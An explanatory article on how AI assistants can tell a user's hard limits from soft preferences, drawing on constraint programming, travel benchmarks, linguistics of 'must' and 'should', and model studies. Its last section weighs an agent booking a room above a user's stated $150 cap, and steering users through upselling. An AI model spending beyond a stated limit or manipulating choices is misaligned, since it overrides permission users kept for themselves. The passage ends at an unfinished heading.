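# Hard constraints and soft preferences in requests to AI assistants

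## What is the difference between a hard constraint and a soft preference?

People who ask an AI assistant to find a hotel, order groceries or arrange a meeting usually give several conditions at once. A *hard constraint*, or limit, is a condition that must hold. For example, a person with a nut allergy cannot eat the almond cake, however good and cheap it is. A *soft preference*, or wish, is something the person would like, such as a room near the station, but would give up for enough of something else.

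The difference matters more as assistants become agents, meaning AI models that take actions such as searching, booking and paying as well as answering. A user can ignore a bad suggestion from a chatbot, but an agent that mistakes a hard constraint for a soft preference may spend the user's money before the user notices the error.

Hard constraints determine which options are allowed, and soft preferences rank the ones that remain. *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization* (Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2008) illustrates this with someone buying a PC. A buyer who sets a minimum screen size considers only the machines that meet it. A buyer who would like a webcam and a low price considers every machine but likes some better than others.

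A soft preference can be strong. A traveller may want a sea view enough to pay $80 extra for it, but the view is still a soft preference if she would give it up to save $100. If it were a hard constraint, she would not give it up for any saving. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) defines a soft constraint in much this way, as one the user would rather see satisfied but accepts may not be, because satisfying it costs too much or conflicts with something else.

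### The scoring formula

The usual way to write this down takes one line:

**maximise Σᵢ wᵢ · sᵢ(x) over all options x in F**

Here x is a single option, such as one hotel. F is the feasible set, which contains every feasible option, meaning one that meets all the hard constraints. The index i runs through the user's wishes. The score sᵢ(x) measures how well option x fulfils wish i, commonly from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The weight wᵢ expresses how much the user cares about that wish compared with the others, and Σ adds up the weighted scores. The hard constraints determine F but don't appear in the sum, so an option that breaks one is excluded no matter how well it fulfils the user's wishes.

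In *COMPASS*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models) on this structure. The tasks are to plan trips to US national parks. To find the right answers, they turn each hard constraint into a database filter, list every combination of bookings that passes every filter, and compute the user's utility for each one. They grade an agent separately on whether its plan is feasible and how high it ranks among the feasible plans.

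The weights are hard to set because users almost never state them. In 127 of the 281 COMPASS tasks, the user gives a "wish list" of optional features and the score is the number satisfied, so every wish has the same weight. *Trip+* (2026), another travel benchmark, scores each soft preference 1, 0.5 or 0, averages the scores within families such as "comfort and pace", and then averages the families. As a result, a wish that is alone in its family counts four times as much as one that shares its family with three others.

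A plain sum also handles some preferences badly. Rossi and colleagues mention a diner who prefers white wine to red if the main course is fish. A score for wine alone can't capture that, so one score has to cover the dish and the wine together.

### Four hotels

Suppose a user writes: "$150 a night at most, ideally within 500 m of the station, breakfast would be nice." The words "at most" mark a limit, while "ideally" and "would be nice" mark wishes. A search returns four hotels. The last two columns of the table give each hotel's total on the two wishes, with illustrative weights of 0.6 for distance and 0.4 for breakfast.

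| Hotel | Price | Distance | Breakfast | Within $150? | Total, distance as yes/no | Total, distance graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $145 | 300 m | no | yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | $165 | 200 m | yes | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | $120 | 900 m | yes | yes | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| D | $95 | 2 km | no | yes | 0 | 0 |

Filtering removes B, which leaves A, C and D as the feasible set to rank. If distance is scored as yes or no, A gets the full weight for distance, C gets the full weight for breakfast, and D gets nothing. The top choice is therefore A or C, depending on whether the user cares more about the station or breakfast. With weights of 0.6 for distance and 0.4 for breakfast, A ranks first.

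Most people, though, would consider 900 m better than 2 km. If the distance score instead falls evenly from 1 at 500 m to 0 at 2 km, C scores 0.73 for distance, its total rises to 0.84, and it beats A with no change in the weights. C now wins whenever breakfast matters more than about 27% as much as distance. The choice between A and C therefore depends on both the weights and how the assistant turns "within 500 m" into a number. The request specifies neither, so both hotels are defensible answers. D is harder to defend, even though it is cheap, because the user asked for a price of $150 or less, not the lowest price.

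Suppose the assistant instead treats the $150 limit as a soft preference with a weight of 0.3, and goes back to yes-or-no scores for distance. The hotels within the limit each gain 0.3, so A totals 0.9, C 0.7 and D 0.3. B gets no points for price but still wins with 1.0, and the user ends up with a room that costs $15 more than their limit. The error of treating a hard constraint as tradable is the *over-loose reading*.

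The opposite mistake is the *over-strict reading*, which treats a soft preference as a requirement. Read this way, the request rules out all four hotels, because A has no breakfast, B costs too much, C is too far away, and D is too far away and has no breakfast. The assistant reports that no hotel matches, although the user would have been content with A or C. The request looks infeasible, meaning that no available option meets all its hard constraints, when three of the four hotels meet the only hard constraint in it. This mistake can also be harder for the user to catch, because a user who checks can see B's price on the screen but can't learn about A and C from a message that nothing was found.

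### Penalties, infinite costs and strict priority

Giving the price a bigger weight fixes the over-loose reading only for some lists of wishes. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3, A totals 1.1 and B totals 1.0, so A wins. But if the user also mentions a gym, free parking and late checkout, each with a weight of 0.2, and only B has them, B totals 1.6 and wins again. The 0.5 points B loses for breaking the limit are a finite penalty, which a hotel with enough other attractions can outweigh.

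A designer who knew every possible wish in advance could set the penalty for breaking a constraint higher than the weights of all the wishes combined, so they could never outweigh it. But in a conversation, the user can always add another wish. Some benefits, such as money saved or hours gained, also have no natural ceiling, so no fixed penalty is sure to exceed them. A penalty that grows with the size of the breach is even weaker close to the limit, because going $2 over adds almost no penalty.

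A soft preference should give way when breaking it gains enough elsewhere. Gerevini and Long give the example of a transport planner who would rather use every airplane than save 100 units of fuel. They express this by making the penalty for leaving a plane idle 100 times the weight on a unit of fuel, so a plan that leaves one plane idle but saves 101 units comes out ahead. The same arithmetic applied to a nut allergy would allow almonds in a cake if they improved the taste enough.

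One solution is to make the penalty for breaking a hard constraint infinite. In *weighted constraint satisfaction*, each combination of choices has a penalty, and the solver looks for the lowest total. Permitted combinations get finite penalties and forbidden ones get infinite penalties, as *Finding Still Lifes with Memetic/Exact Hybrid Algorithms* (2008) explains. In the hotel example, suppose the penalty is 0.6 for missing the distance wish, 0.4 for missing breakfast, and infinity for exceeding $150. The totals are then 0.4 for A, 0.6 for C, 1.0 for D and infinity for B. Further wishes can raise the totals for A, C and D, but never as high as B's. *Tree Projections and Constraint Optimization Problems* (2017) concludes that the mathematics needs no separate category for hard constraints, though the algorithms often still store them differently.

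The other solution is a strict priority order, in which the assistant compares options on the limits first and uses the wishes only to break ties. Rossi and colleagues describe a two-phase method of this kind, which first minimises violations and then uses positive preferences to choose among the best results, "thus not allowing for compensation".

If at least one option is feasible, filtering, infinite costs and strict priority all select the same one. If no option is feasible, a filter returns an empty list and infinite costs leave every option tied at infinity, but a priority order that measures the violations still ranks the options, with the smallest violation first. Whether an assistant should act on that ranking depends on whether *relaxation* (loosening or dropping a condition so that some option becomes feasible) is acceptable.

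Strict priority works much less well between soft preferences. If distance had strict priority over breakfast, a hotel 600 m away without breakfast would rank above one 610 m away with it, and hardly anyone chooses hotels that way.

### Where the distinction comes from

The terms come from constraint programming, a branch of AI older than language models, in which the user states the conditions and a general-purpose solver searches for a combination of choices that meets them all. A classical constraint is either satisfied or violated. Rossi and colleagues use a university timetable to show the limits of this approach. The rule that no teacher can teach two classes at once is a real constraint, while a teacher's wish not to work on Fridays is a preference. If all such preferences are entered as constraints, there may be no timetable that satisfies them all. This is the same error as an assistant's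 over-strict reading of a request.

In the early 1990s researchers began to give constraints more than two levels of satisfaction, which is why these are called "soft constraints". Their proposals differed in how to combine the levels. With weighted constraints, the levels are added up. With fuzzy constraints, an option is rated by its worst score alone, a cautious rule that suits medicine or aerospace. Among the feasible hotels with graded distance, this rule favors C whatever the weights, since C's worst score is 0.73 and A's is 0. Two general frameworks brought these variants together in the mid-1990s. *Semiring-Based and Valued CSPs Revisited*, by Bistarelli, Fargier and colleagues, describes the move to soft constraints as a "shift from feasibility to valuation". According to *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016), the older problem, with only hard constraints,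 is a special case of the newer one in which the only penalties are zero and "forbidden".

Researchers in automated planning, which looks for sequences of actions, took up the idea later. Gerevini and Long's PDDL3 extended the standard language of the International Planning Competition so that a user could state both strong and soft conditions. A valid plan must satisfy every strong condition, while the soft ones only affect how it compares with other valid plans. A user who wants all the tourists to see Paris can write this as one preference, which a plan violates once however many tourists miss out, or as one preference per tourist, so that each tourist who misses out counts as a separate violation. An assistant booking for four friends, three of whom would like breakfast, likewise has to choose whether to treat this as one preference or three.

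### The labels vary between papers

Researchers who test AI assistants use "hard" and "soft" in several senses, so scores for "hard constraints" in two papers may measure quite different things.

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an influential travel benchmark, applies "hard constraint" to any need stated in the user's query. Its list includes budget, room type, cuisine and means of transport, even though the paper calls transport a "preference". The label does little harm inside the benchmark, because the team made sure that every query has at least one plan that satisfies everything. In a live search, insisting on Italian food could leave no results. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) reuses the same data but has the user ask for a cuisine "if possible", and it treats that request as soft and ranks the budget above it. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025),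 a travel-planning system, is over-strict by definition, because it puts the "requirements or preferences" a user states into one set of explicit constraints, all of which a feasible plan must satisfy.

*WorldTravel* (2026) departs from ordinary usage in the other direction. Its hard constraints concern only time, such as opening hours and entry slots. Its soft constraints include choosing the right type of ticket, adding up the price correctly and booking the hotel the user asked for, sometimes by name. Users wouldn't accept a wrong total in exchange for improvements elsewhere in the plan. The benchmark uses "soft" for constraints it checks only once the timetable works.

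The sense most likely to mislead comes from research on instruction following, which trains and tests language models on requests such as "answer in three bullet points". In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) call a constraint hard if simple rules or code can verify it, as with length, and soft if checking it takes a judgement about meaning, as with style. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) makes the same distinction, classing "exactly 100 words" as hard and an emotional tone as soft, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still equates hard constraints with rules that a program can check. The answer has to satisfy both kinds, so a soft constraint in this sense is not a preference that can be traded against others.

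Whether a program can check a condition doesn't determine whether the user would give it up. "Under 200 words if you can" is easy to check but is only a wish. "Don't let my mother guess from this letter that I'm ill" takes judgement to check, and good style wouldn't make up for breaking it. The training reward in VerIF does let success on one kind of constraint partly make up for failure on another. Peng and colleagues average the scores for hard and soft constraints, so an answer that fails the hard constraints and passes the soft ones still earns half the reward. Multiplying the two scores, an alternative they mention, would give it nothing.

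A hard constraint can become a soft preference, or the reverse, while a person is planning. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), Sun, Cao and colleagues interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents. One traveller moved her dates to catch the whale-watching season, so dates that might have looked fixed were flexible. Another, looking for somewhere to eat with her child, started with only a general idea of "kid-friendly". She formed a limit on noise when she read a review that called one restaurant the noisiest the reviewer had ever been to, and she immediately ruled it out.

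## How can an assistant tell which one the user means?

The traveller who ruled out the noisy restaurant was choosing for herself, so she never had to say how firm her limit was. An assistant choosing for her would have to judge this from only her request, whatever it knows of her circumstances and past choices, and a general idea of what people tend to insist on. The verbs, hedges and numbers in a request are part of the evidence, but the circumstances often matter more than the wording.

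### "Must", "should" and "if possible"

Linguists sort English expressions of requirement by strength. "Must" and "have to" express *strong necessity*, while "should" and "ought to" express *weak necessity*. It sounds natural to say "The hotel should have a lift. In fact, it must", because the second sentence is stronger than the first. The reverse, "It must have a lift. In fact, it should", sounds confused.

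Hohaus, Weingartz and Boomars (2024) explain the difference with an approach they take from Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou, among others. It treats both kinds of verb as statements about a set of possibilities:

**must p: p is true throughout B**

**should p: p is true throughout best(B)**

Here p is a condition, such as "the hotel has a lift", and B contains every possibility that meets the firm requirements. The smaller set best(B) contains the members of B that rank highest on further considerations, such as comfort. Anything that must hold therefore also should hold, but not the other way round. This is similar to the scoring formula for options, where B corresponds to the feasible set F and the further considerations determine the ranking.

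Hohaus and colleagues give the example of taking the train to Harlem when only the A-line goes there. "You must take the A-line" is fine, but "you should take the A-line" is odd, because there is no other train to weigh it against. "Should" therefore suggests that the speaker has other acceptable options in mind. If a user writes "the hotel should be near the station", the assistant has some reason to think that a hotel farther away would be acceptable.

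The word "should" is only a hint that the user is stating a preference, because people also use it to list requirements. A vegan who writes "it should be vegan" will reject anything else. Polite wording can also make a requirement sound optional. "I'd like a table for six" sounds like a wish, but six people won't fit at a table for four.

"Have to" often points to a requirement that someone else set. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of obligation words in human and AI-written text, contrasts a parent's "you have to" with a notice that "patrons must", which claims a different kind of authority. When a user writes "I have to be there by nine", the requirement usually comes from an employer or a timetable. The user can't waive it, so it is probably a hard constraint.

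A user who writes "if possible" is more explicit that the condition may fail, but doesn't say how much the assistant should give up to meet it. Taken literally, "near the station if possible" means that the assistant should drop the location only when no feasible hotel is nearby. It would then choose a $150 room beside the station over an $80 room five minutes' walk farther away. Most users probably mean "near the station unless it costs a lot more". "Would be nice" has no such literal reading and is a clearer sign of a wish the user would trade for something else.

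### A convention that fixes the meanings

The engineers who write the internet's technical standards had the same problem with these verbs and solved it by definition. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, a document better known as RFC 2119, defines three main levels:

- MUST marks an absolute requirement.
- SHOULD marks something that a reader may have valid reasons to ignore in particular circumstances, after weighing the full implications.
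- MAY marks something truly optional.

These definitions left readers unsure whether a lower-case "must" had the same special meaning. Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, settled this by restricting the special meanings to capitals, so that in lower case the words keep their normal English senses. Leiba adds that plenty of binding text in the standards uses none of the keywords. Similarly, a user who says "I don't eat pork" is stating a requirement without using a word like "must".

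A user could write the hotel request this way: the price MUST be $150 or less, the hotel SHOULD be within 500 m of the station, and the room MAY have twin beds. These levels don't match limits and wishes exactly. SHOULD is firmer than most wishes because departing from it takes a good reason, and a slightly better breakfast probably wouldn't justify a hotel farther from the station. MAY gives permission, and a user who would accept twin beds doesn't necessarily want them, so the clause can add hotels to the feasible set but doesn't raise any hotel's score.

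Bradner also tells authors to use imperatives such as MUST sparingly, where systems need them to work together or where they prevent harm. A user who puts MUST beside every condition invites the assistant to read the request too strictly.

Writing instructions in RFC 2119 style can help models follow them, though the capitalized keywords seem to contribute little. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that rewriting agents' written work procedures in this style raised the success rate of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, from 61% to 83% across 12 domains. About 18 of those 22 points reflected steps the model had actually carried out. But in early experiments, inserting the keywords alone made a negligible difference. The successful rewrite also named the tool for each step, gave thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases. By the same logic, a user would gain less from "it MUST be cheap" than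 from "no more than $150 including tax, and ask me if nothing qualifies".

### "Under $200", "about $200" and "$200"

People often use numbers loosely, even though a number looks like the firmest kind of condition. Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, considers someone who says that Mary arrived at three o'clock when she arrived fifteen seconds after three. He argues that the statement is strictly false but close enough for practical purposes. Every expression has what he calls a *pragmatic halo*, a set of nearby values whose differences from the literal one don't matter in the situation. Words such as "exactly", which he calls *slack regulators*, shrink the halo.

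The width of the halo, or how much imprecision is acceptable, depends on the purpose. Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep. They can treat the townspeople as asleep if a few insomniacs are still up at home, but not if the lookouts are awake.

Upper limits have halos as well. Lauer points out in *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* that a speaker can blamelessly say "Mary was here by three" while knowing that she came at 3:02. It doesn't follow that "under $200" covers headphones at $203. The speaker is describing a past event and knows that two minutes made no difference, but the shopper is giving an instruction, and the assistant would be deciding for them that $3 makes no difference. It makes none to someone with a rough idea of what headphones cost, but it does to someone with $200 on a gift card. The assistant can't tell from the phrase which of them is writing,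 so the literal limit is the better reading until something else in the request suggests slack.

"About $200" explicitly allows prices a little above or below $200. A pair at $210 qualifies, but a pair at $60 may not be what the user has in mind, because the phrase also suggests a level of quality.

Linguists disagree about how to interpret a number that has no qualifier. Krifka proposes that round numbers in measurements tend to be approximate, so "100 meters" is less precise than "103 meters". On that view, a budget of "$200" is looser than one of "$195".

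Katzir and Ariel (2026) tested the idea with counts of objects in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*. In one experiment, 236 people read sentences such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" and judged whether, according to the speaker, there were 27–33 marbles. After a plain number, 10% accepted the range, compared with 6% after "exactly" and 86% after "about". Round and non-round numbers gave nearly the same result. The training examples may have made people stricter, so a second experiment dropped them and replaced the range with "close to 30". This time, 37% accepted it after a plain number, still far below the 87% after "about".

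Another 420 participants judged whether a number reasonably described a slightly different count, and they were more lenient with round numbers. People evidently know that speakers round numbers, but they mostly take a particular number literally.

People may interpret numbers more loosely for prices than for marbles. Katzir and Ariel cite work by Beltrama and Schwarz in which 35–45% of participants accepted a round figure such as 200 for a measured value of 207.06. Budgets differ from both because the tolerance is mainly for lower amounts. A shopper with $200 to spend rarely objects to paying $180.

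These experiments support taking the number as stated and adding slack only when the request gives a reason to. "My budget is $200" sets a ceiling, but "I'm after a $200 jacket" gives an approximate price, so a $210 jacket might well suit. What the number covers can matter more than how round it is. A room at $145 a night is within a $150 limit before tax, but a 12% tax brings it to $162.40.

### Do language models read these words as people do?

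Direct tests are scarce, and the closest ones use statements of duty or reports of past prices in place of requests to an assistant.

*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) compares how people and language models rank four expressions of obligation. People put "must" first, followed by "ought to", "should" and "have to". The models' order was the same except that "ought to" came ahead of "must". This ranking is a poor guide to requests because the study concerns moral and social norms. Both groups ranked "have to" last, but in "I have to be at the airport by six" it marks a very firm condition. A model that applied the ranking to shopping requests might also mistake some wishes for requirements.

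The evidence on numbers is better. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro read short scenes in which someone says what a kettle, watch or laptop cost, then estimated how likely various actual prices were. Their estimates correlated moderately with people's, from 0.37 to 0.53. People were slightly more likely to read sharp numbers such as $51 as exact than round ones, while the models were much more likely to read the round numbers as exact.

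When asked how likely someone was to pay each amount, the models gave answers that correlated with people's at about 0.9, but they failed to use this knowledge of prices to work out what the speaker meant. A single worked example that went through the speaker's possible aims and the likely prices raised the correlations for interpreting the speaker's meaning to between 0.56 and 0.60.

Newer models still read such statements literally. In one scene from *CogGym* (2026), which reruns psychology experiments on AI models, Fred says his new laptop cost $51. People doubted this, putting only about 19% of their probability on $51 and spreading the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000. GPT-5.2 put about 80% on $51 and Gemini put 100%. Claude Opus put 90–95% on it in half of its runs and rated every price equally in the others.

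Reading a request literally is often useful, since an assistant that takes "$200" to mean $200 won't overspend. It is a mistake when the user is exaggerating, as in "I'd pay a million dollars for a quiet room".

Wording can also affect whether a model follows an instruction that is clearly a requirement. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) describes a test in which models had to use a given keyword exactly once. Across six models, 77% of answers complied when the instruction was positive, 55% when it was a prohibition, and 44% when it told the model what to avoid. In an analysis that included a seventh model, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 23% with the positive wording to 59% with "avoid". The models seem to have often avoided the keyword itself instead of the wrong count.

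GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral did much worse with the negative wordings, while Claude Haiku's results hardly changed. With models like the first four, "$150 or less" is probably safer than "avoid anything over $150".

A requirement may also weaken when a model restates it. *The Deontic Gap* reports that AI-written text uses fewer words of positive obligation than human writing in every comparison. If agents write notes to each other the same way, "must have step-free access" could become "step-free access preferred" by the time it reaches the booking agent. The study didn't examine notes between agents, but a designer could easily check them for this change.

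### The evidence outside the wording

**A stated reason** is often the most informative cue. A user might ask for "no nuts" because their daughter is allergic or because they don't like the crunch. The allergy makes the request a hard constraint that also covers ground almonds and perhaps traces, while the dislike makes it a soft preference that probably allows ground almonds. Likewise, $900 is a limit for a tenant who can't pay more because her salary is fixed, but it may be a target for one who is trying to save.

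A user's reason can also show that the stated condition stands in for another one. Someone who asks for a hotel near the station "because my train leaves at 5:40" needs to catch the train. If taxis run reliably at that hour, a hotel 2 km away might meet that need.

**The consequences of a breach** help even when the user gives no reason. A number is probably a hard constraint, and small differences matter, if passing it causes a sudden loss, such as missing the last train at 23:40 or having a card stop working at its credit limit. When the loss grows gradually, as when each extra 100 m makes a walk slightly more tiring, the number is more likely to be a rough guide to what the user would like. For example, arriving at 3:02 does no harm if Mary is meeting a friend for coffee, but she misses her train if it leaves at 3:00.

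**Whether the action can be undone** is weaker evidence of what the user means. "Ideally with a balcony" is a soft preference whether or not the room is refundable. Reversibility mainly affects how sure the assistant needs to be before it acts, because a wrong guess does more harm when it can't be undone.

**Who else is affected** matters because users can relax only their own conditions. An employee whose company caps hotels at $150 may be happy to go higher, but she can't waive the cap. When she orders lunch for a colleague who keeps halal, she can't relax that condition either, and she may not know its details. People also soften other people's needs when they pass them on, so "My mother would prefer no stairs" may mean that she can't climb them.

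**Earlier choices** can rule out a hard constraint more easily than they can confirm one. If a user knowingly booked a hotel without breakfast last month, and had alternatives, breakfast was not a hard constraint on that trip. But if he turned down a hotel without breakfast, his reason may have had nothing to do with breakfast.

*Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a kitchen robot. A user watches two versions of a task and prefers the one in which the robot closes the cupboards and puts the snacks out before the dishes. Her choice doesn't show whether she cares about the cupboards, the snacks or both. The researchers therefore train their system to predict a probability for each possible preference. The robot learns only soft preferences, because the researchers assume it already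 knows the hard constraints. A shopping assistant usually has to work out both the constraints and the preferences.

### How firm are people about their own limits?

An assistant's starting guess should depend on how often people stick to the limits they state. *Signals, not constraints* (2026), an essay by someone who worked on an advertising platform, argues that most stated limits are really priorities. According to the essay, an advertiser who says "California" usually means that California matters more, but would also welcome valuable customers elsewhere. The platform began to treat such inputs as weights, and its revenue rose.

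That is one person's account, and rising revenue is weak support for it. A platform can earn more by spending advertisers' money in places they didn't ask for, even if the advertisers dislike the results. An advertiser can also spread a budget over many small bets, which someone booking a single hotel room can't do.

*U-Define* (2026) presents a planning tool that lets users label their constraints as hard or soft. It draws on earlier work in which users struggled with constraints whose strictness changed with the context, as it did for the travellers Sun and colleagues interviewed.

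None of this shows how often people exceed their own budgets. To measure that, a study would have to record each buyer's limit before shopping and compare it with the price paid. Even a high rate wouldn't show that buyers would let someone else exceed their limits. A buyer who spends $20 more on a better jacket has made that decision herself after seeing the jacket, and she might not have let someone else make it for her.

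### Weighing the cues together

These cues often disagree, and an assistant needs some way to combine them. The model of human listeners that Tsvilodub and colleagues use has a suitable form. A listener considers how likely each meaning was beforehand, and how likely a speaker with that meaning would be to choose these words. Applied to a condition in a request, this gives:

**P(hard | words) ∝ P(words | hard) × P(hard)**

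P(hard) is the chance that a condition of this kind is a hard constraint, before the assistant considers how the user phrased it. P(words | hard) is the chance that someone with such a constraint would phrase it this way. The assistant makes the same calculation for "soft" and scales the two results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that 2% of people who ask for a cute café would reject any other kind, and that these people are three times as likely as the rest to say "need". Then "I need a cute café" has about a 6% chance of expressing a hard constraint, up from 2% before considering the word "need".

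Suppose a user says "I don't eat pork". To use invented figures, suppose also that 90% of people who mention avoiding pork would refuse a dish containing it, and that they are half as likely as the other 10% to put it so mildly. The mild wording then lowers the probability that this user would refuse the dish from 90% to about 82%. What a condition is about can matter more than whether its verb is strong or weak.

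"Cute" is also a problem as a requirement because people disagree about what counts as cute. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) call such properties *soft attributes* and measure their softness by how many valid interpretations a description allows. This differs from the softness of a preference, since a vague condition can still be a hard constraint. A user who asks for "somewhere quiet, I get migraines" hasn't specified a noise level but still needs the place to be quiet.

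The table applies these cues to eight short requests.

| Request | Likely reading | Deciding cue | What would change the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find me somewhere for dinner. I don't eat pork." | Hard for the user's own dish; the restaurant may serve pork to others | A plain statement about diet | "But I'll try the local ham" |
| "I need a cute café for Saturday." | Saturday is hard, "cute" is soft | Little follows if the café is plain | "It's for a photo shoot" |
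| "Headphones under $200." | Hard limit at $200 | "Under" sets a ceiling, and nothing suggests slack | "Or a bit more if they're much better" |
| "Headphones, about $200." | Soft target with room on both sides | "About" | "That's what's left on my gift card" |
| "Fly me home on Friday, my sister's wedding is on Saturday at two." | Arriving in time is hard; Friday is probably a safety margin | The reason, and a loss nobody can make good | "I'm also at the rehearsal on Friday night" |
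| "The restaurant should be step-free, my father uses a wheelchair." | Hard, despite "should" | The reason, and another person bears the cost | "He can manage a step or two" |
| "I'd like an aisle seat." | Soft | Mild wording and a small loss | "I've just had knee surgery" |
| "Set up a call with Priya, no mornings please." The user freely accepted two 11:00 calls last month. | Early mornings are probably out; 11:00 may be fine | Earlier choices | "I've started a morning course" |

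The call with Priya is the least certain of the eight. The user may have started protecting her mornings because of those two calls, and then the same history would support the opposite reading.

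## May an assistant go past a stated limit if it thinks the user would agree?

A user writes "$150 a night at most", and the assistant correctly treats this as a limit. It finds a $148 room 900 m from the station without breakfast, and a $152 room 200 m away with breakfast. Based on the information it has about her, it predicts she would pick the $152 room if she saw both. May it book that room without asking?

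### The case for flexibility

People often set limits before they know what is on offer. This user may have typed $150 because it is a round number close to what she paid last time. If she had known that a few more dollars would buy breakfast and a much shorter walk, she might have written $155. The travellers whom Sun and colleagues interviewed revised their conditions in this way as they learned more about their options.

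Few limits are absolute. Unless a user's travel budget comes from something like an employer's cap, an assistant that treats it as exact gives her a worse trip to stay within a limit she would have changed.

On this view, the assistant should estimate what the user would choose and act on the estimate. Let p be the probability that she would accept the $152 room, g her gain over the $148 room if she would, and l her loss if she wouldn't. The assistant should then book the $152 room when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

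**p × g > (1 − p) × l, which is the same as p > l / (g + l)**

Suppose that breakfast and the better location are worth $32 to her. She pays $4 more for them, so g is $28. Suppose her most likely reason to refuse is that her employer reimburses nothing if the price is above $150. She would then pay $152 herself and get $32 worth of extras, which leaves her $120 worse off than in the reimbursed room. The assistant should book if p is above 120/148, or about 81%, so it should go ahead if it is 95% sure.

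### The limit as a permission

The reply is that this calculation uses the limit only as evidence of the user's taste. "At most $150" also sets how much of her money the assistant may commit without asking her. Similarly, if a woman asks a friend to bid up to $150 for a lamp at an auction and the friend wins it for $152, she may love the lamp and still object, because the friend made a decision she had kept for herself. A limit can therefore bind the assistant even if it is not a hard constraint for the user.

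Some people also set limits to restrain their own later choices. A user who tends to overspend may set a $150 cap on a room because she knows she would say yes to $152 once she saw the breakfast. The assistant would be right to predict that she would agree at that moment, but she set the cap to guard against that weakness, and she might not agree when she looks at her bank statement.

Reading limits strictly also preserves the plainest way to ask for a firm cap. If assistants may exceed "at most $150", a user who can't spend more than that might ask for $140 to be safe, and an assistant that learned to expect this would add still more slack. Under a strict reading, a user who is happy to go over needs only a few extra words, such as "about $150" or "a few dollars more is fine".

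### The same room for three users

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each send the assistant the same request, with different reasons for the $150.

| User | Reason for the limit | If the assistant books at $152 | If it books at $148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her employer reimburses nothing above $150 | She pays for the room herself | Her employer pays, and she has a longer walk |
| Ben | He picked a round number | He gets the room he would have chosen | He misses a room worth $28 more to him and may never learn of it |
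| Chloe | She is trying to stop overspending | She enjoys the room and breaks her own rule | She keeps to her rule |

Both sides would want the assistant to book the $148 room for Ana if it knew about her employer, but they disagree about Ben. A defender of flexibility would argue that he is $28 better off and has lost nothing he values. The other side would reply that he has lost the choice, although that is a minor complaint over $2, and many people in his position wouldn't mind.

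Ana's and Chloe's cases are the stronger reason not to book, because the assistant receives the same words from all three and may not know their reasons. If an assistant whose guesses are right 95% of the time made a million such bookings, then with the figures above, 950,000 users would gain $28 each and 50,000 would lose $120 each. The total gain of $26.6 million exceeds the total loss of $6 million, so booking is the better choice under the formula. But the people who lose get none of the gains, and each of them had told the assistant not to spend that much.

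### Showing the room instead of booking it

The assistant can also offer both rooms and let the user choose, so Ben can take the $152 room and Ana can turn it down. This narrows the dispute a good deal, because offering both usually works out better even by the calculations of those who favor flexibility.

If the user chooses well, showing her both rooms has an expected value of p × g − c, where c is the dollar value of her attention and of any harm from delay. Booking the $152 room outright has an expected value of p × g − (1 − p) × l. Booking outright is better only if (1 − p) × l is less than c. With a 95% chance that she would accept and a possible loss of $120, (1 − p) × l is $6, so the assistant should show her the room unless c is more than $6. The case for flexibility is strongest when she is on a plane and the room is about to go, because c may then be that high. She could prepare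 for this by giving the assistant permission in advance.

To label an over-limit option clearly, an assistant should present the option within the limit first and say how far the other exceeds it: "This room is $148, within your limit. Another is $152, which is $2 over, but it is 200 m from the station and includes breakfast." Both prices should include the same taxes and fees. An assistant that lists the $152 room under "hotels matching your request" hides a decision that the user should make.

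Some actions fall between showing the user an option and buying it, such as selecting the $152 room on the payment page or reserving it with free cancellation. A useful test is to ask what happens if the user does nothing. If the assistant writes "I'll take the $152 room in ten minutes unless you object", it treats her silence as consent to exceed her limit. A cancellable reservation reduces the loss from a wrong guess, but she still has to notice it and cancel in time, and a temporary charge could put her over her card's limit.

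### When the extra option becomes pressure

A seller can nearly always find something slightly better for slightly more than the customer wanted to pay. If an assistant adds an over-limit room to every search, it is upselling, even if it labels the room accurately. It might describe the $152 room warmly and the $148 room in one flat line, or choose a poor room within the limit so that the more expensive one looks better. A user who accepts $152 may next see a room at $165, and although she makes each decision herself, the assistant chooses which rooms she compares.

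An assistant that mentions a much better room at $2 over the limit should also mention a $110 room that is nearly as good as the $148 one. A designer could check this by counting how often the assistant makes each kind of suggestion and seeing whether the more expensive rooms earn the company a larger commission.

Showing an option that breaks the limit can also be a mistake when nobody profits from it. Chloe set her limit to avoid temptation, and seeing the $152 room would tempt her. If she writes "don't show me anything over $150", the limit covers what the assistant displays as well as what it buys. Ana can't waive her employer's cap, so the extra room is of no use to her. An assistant also has no good reason to show an almond cake to someone with a nut allergy, even with a clear label.

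### OpenAI's Model Spec

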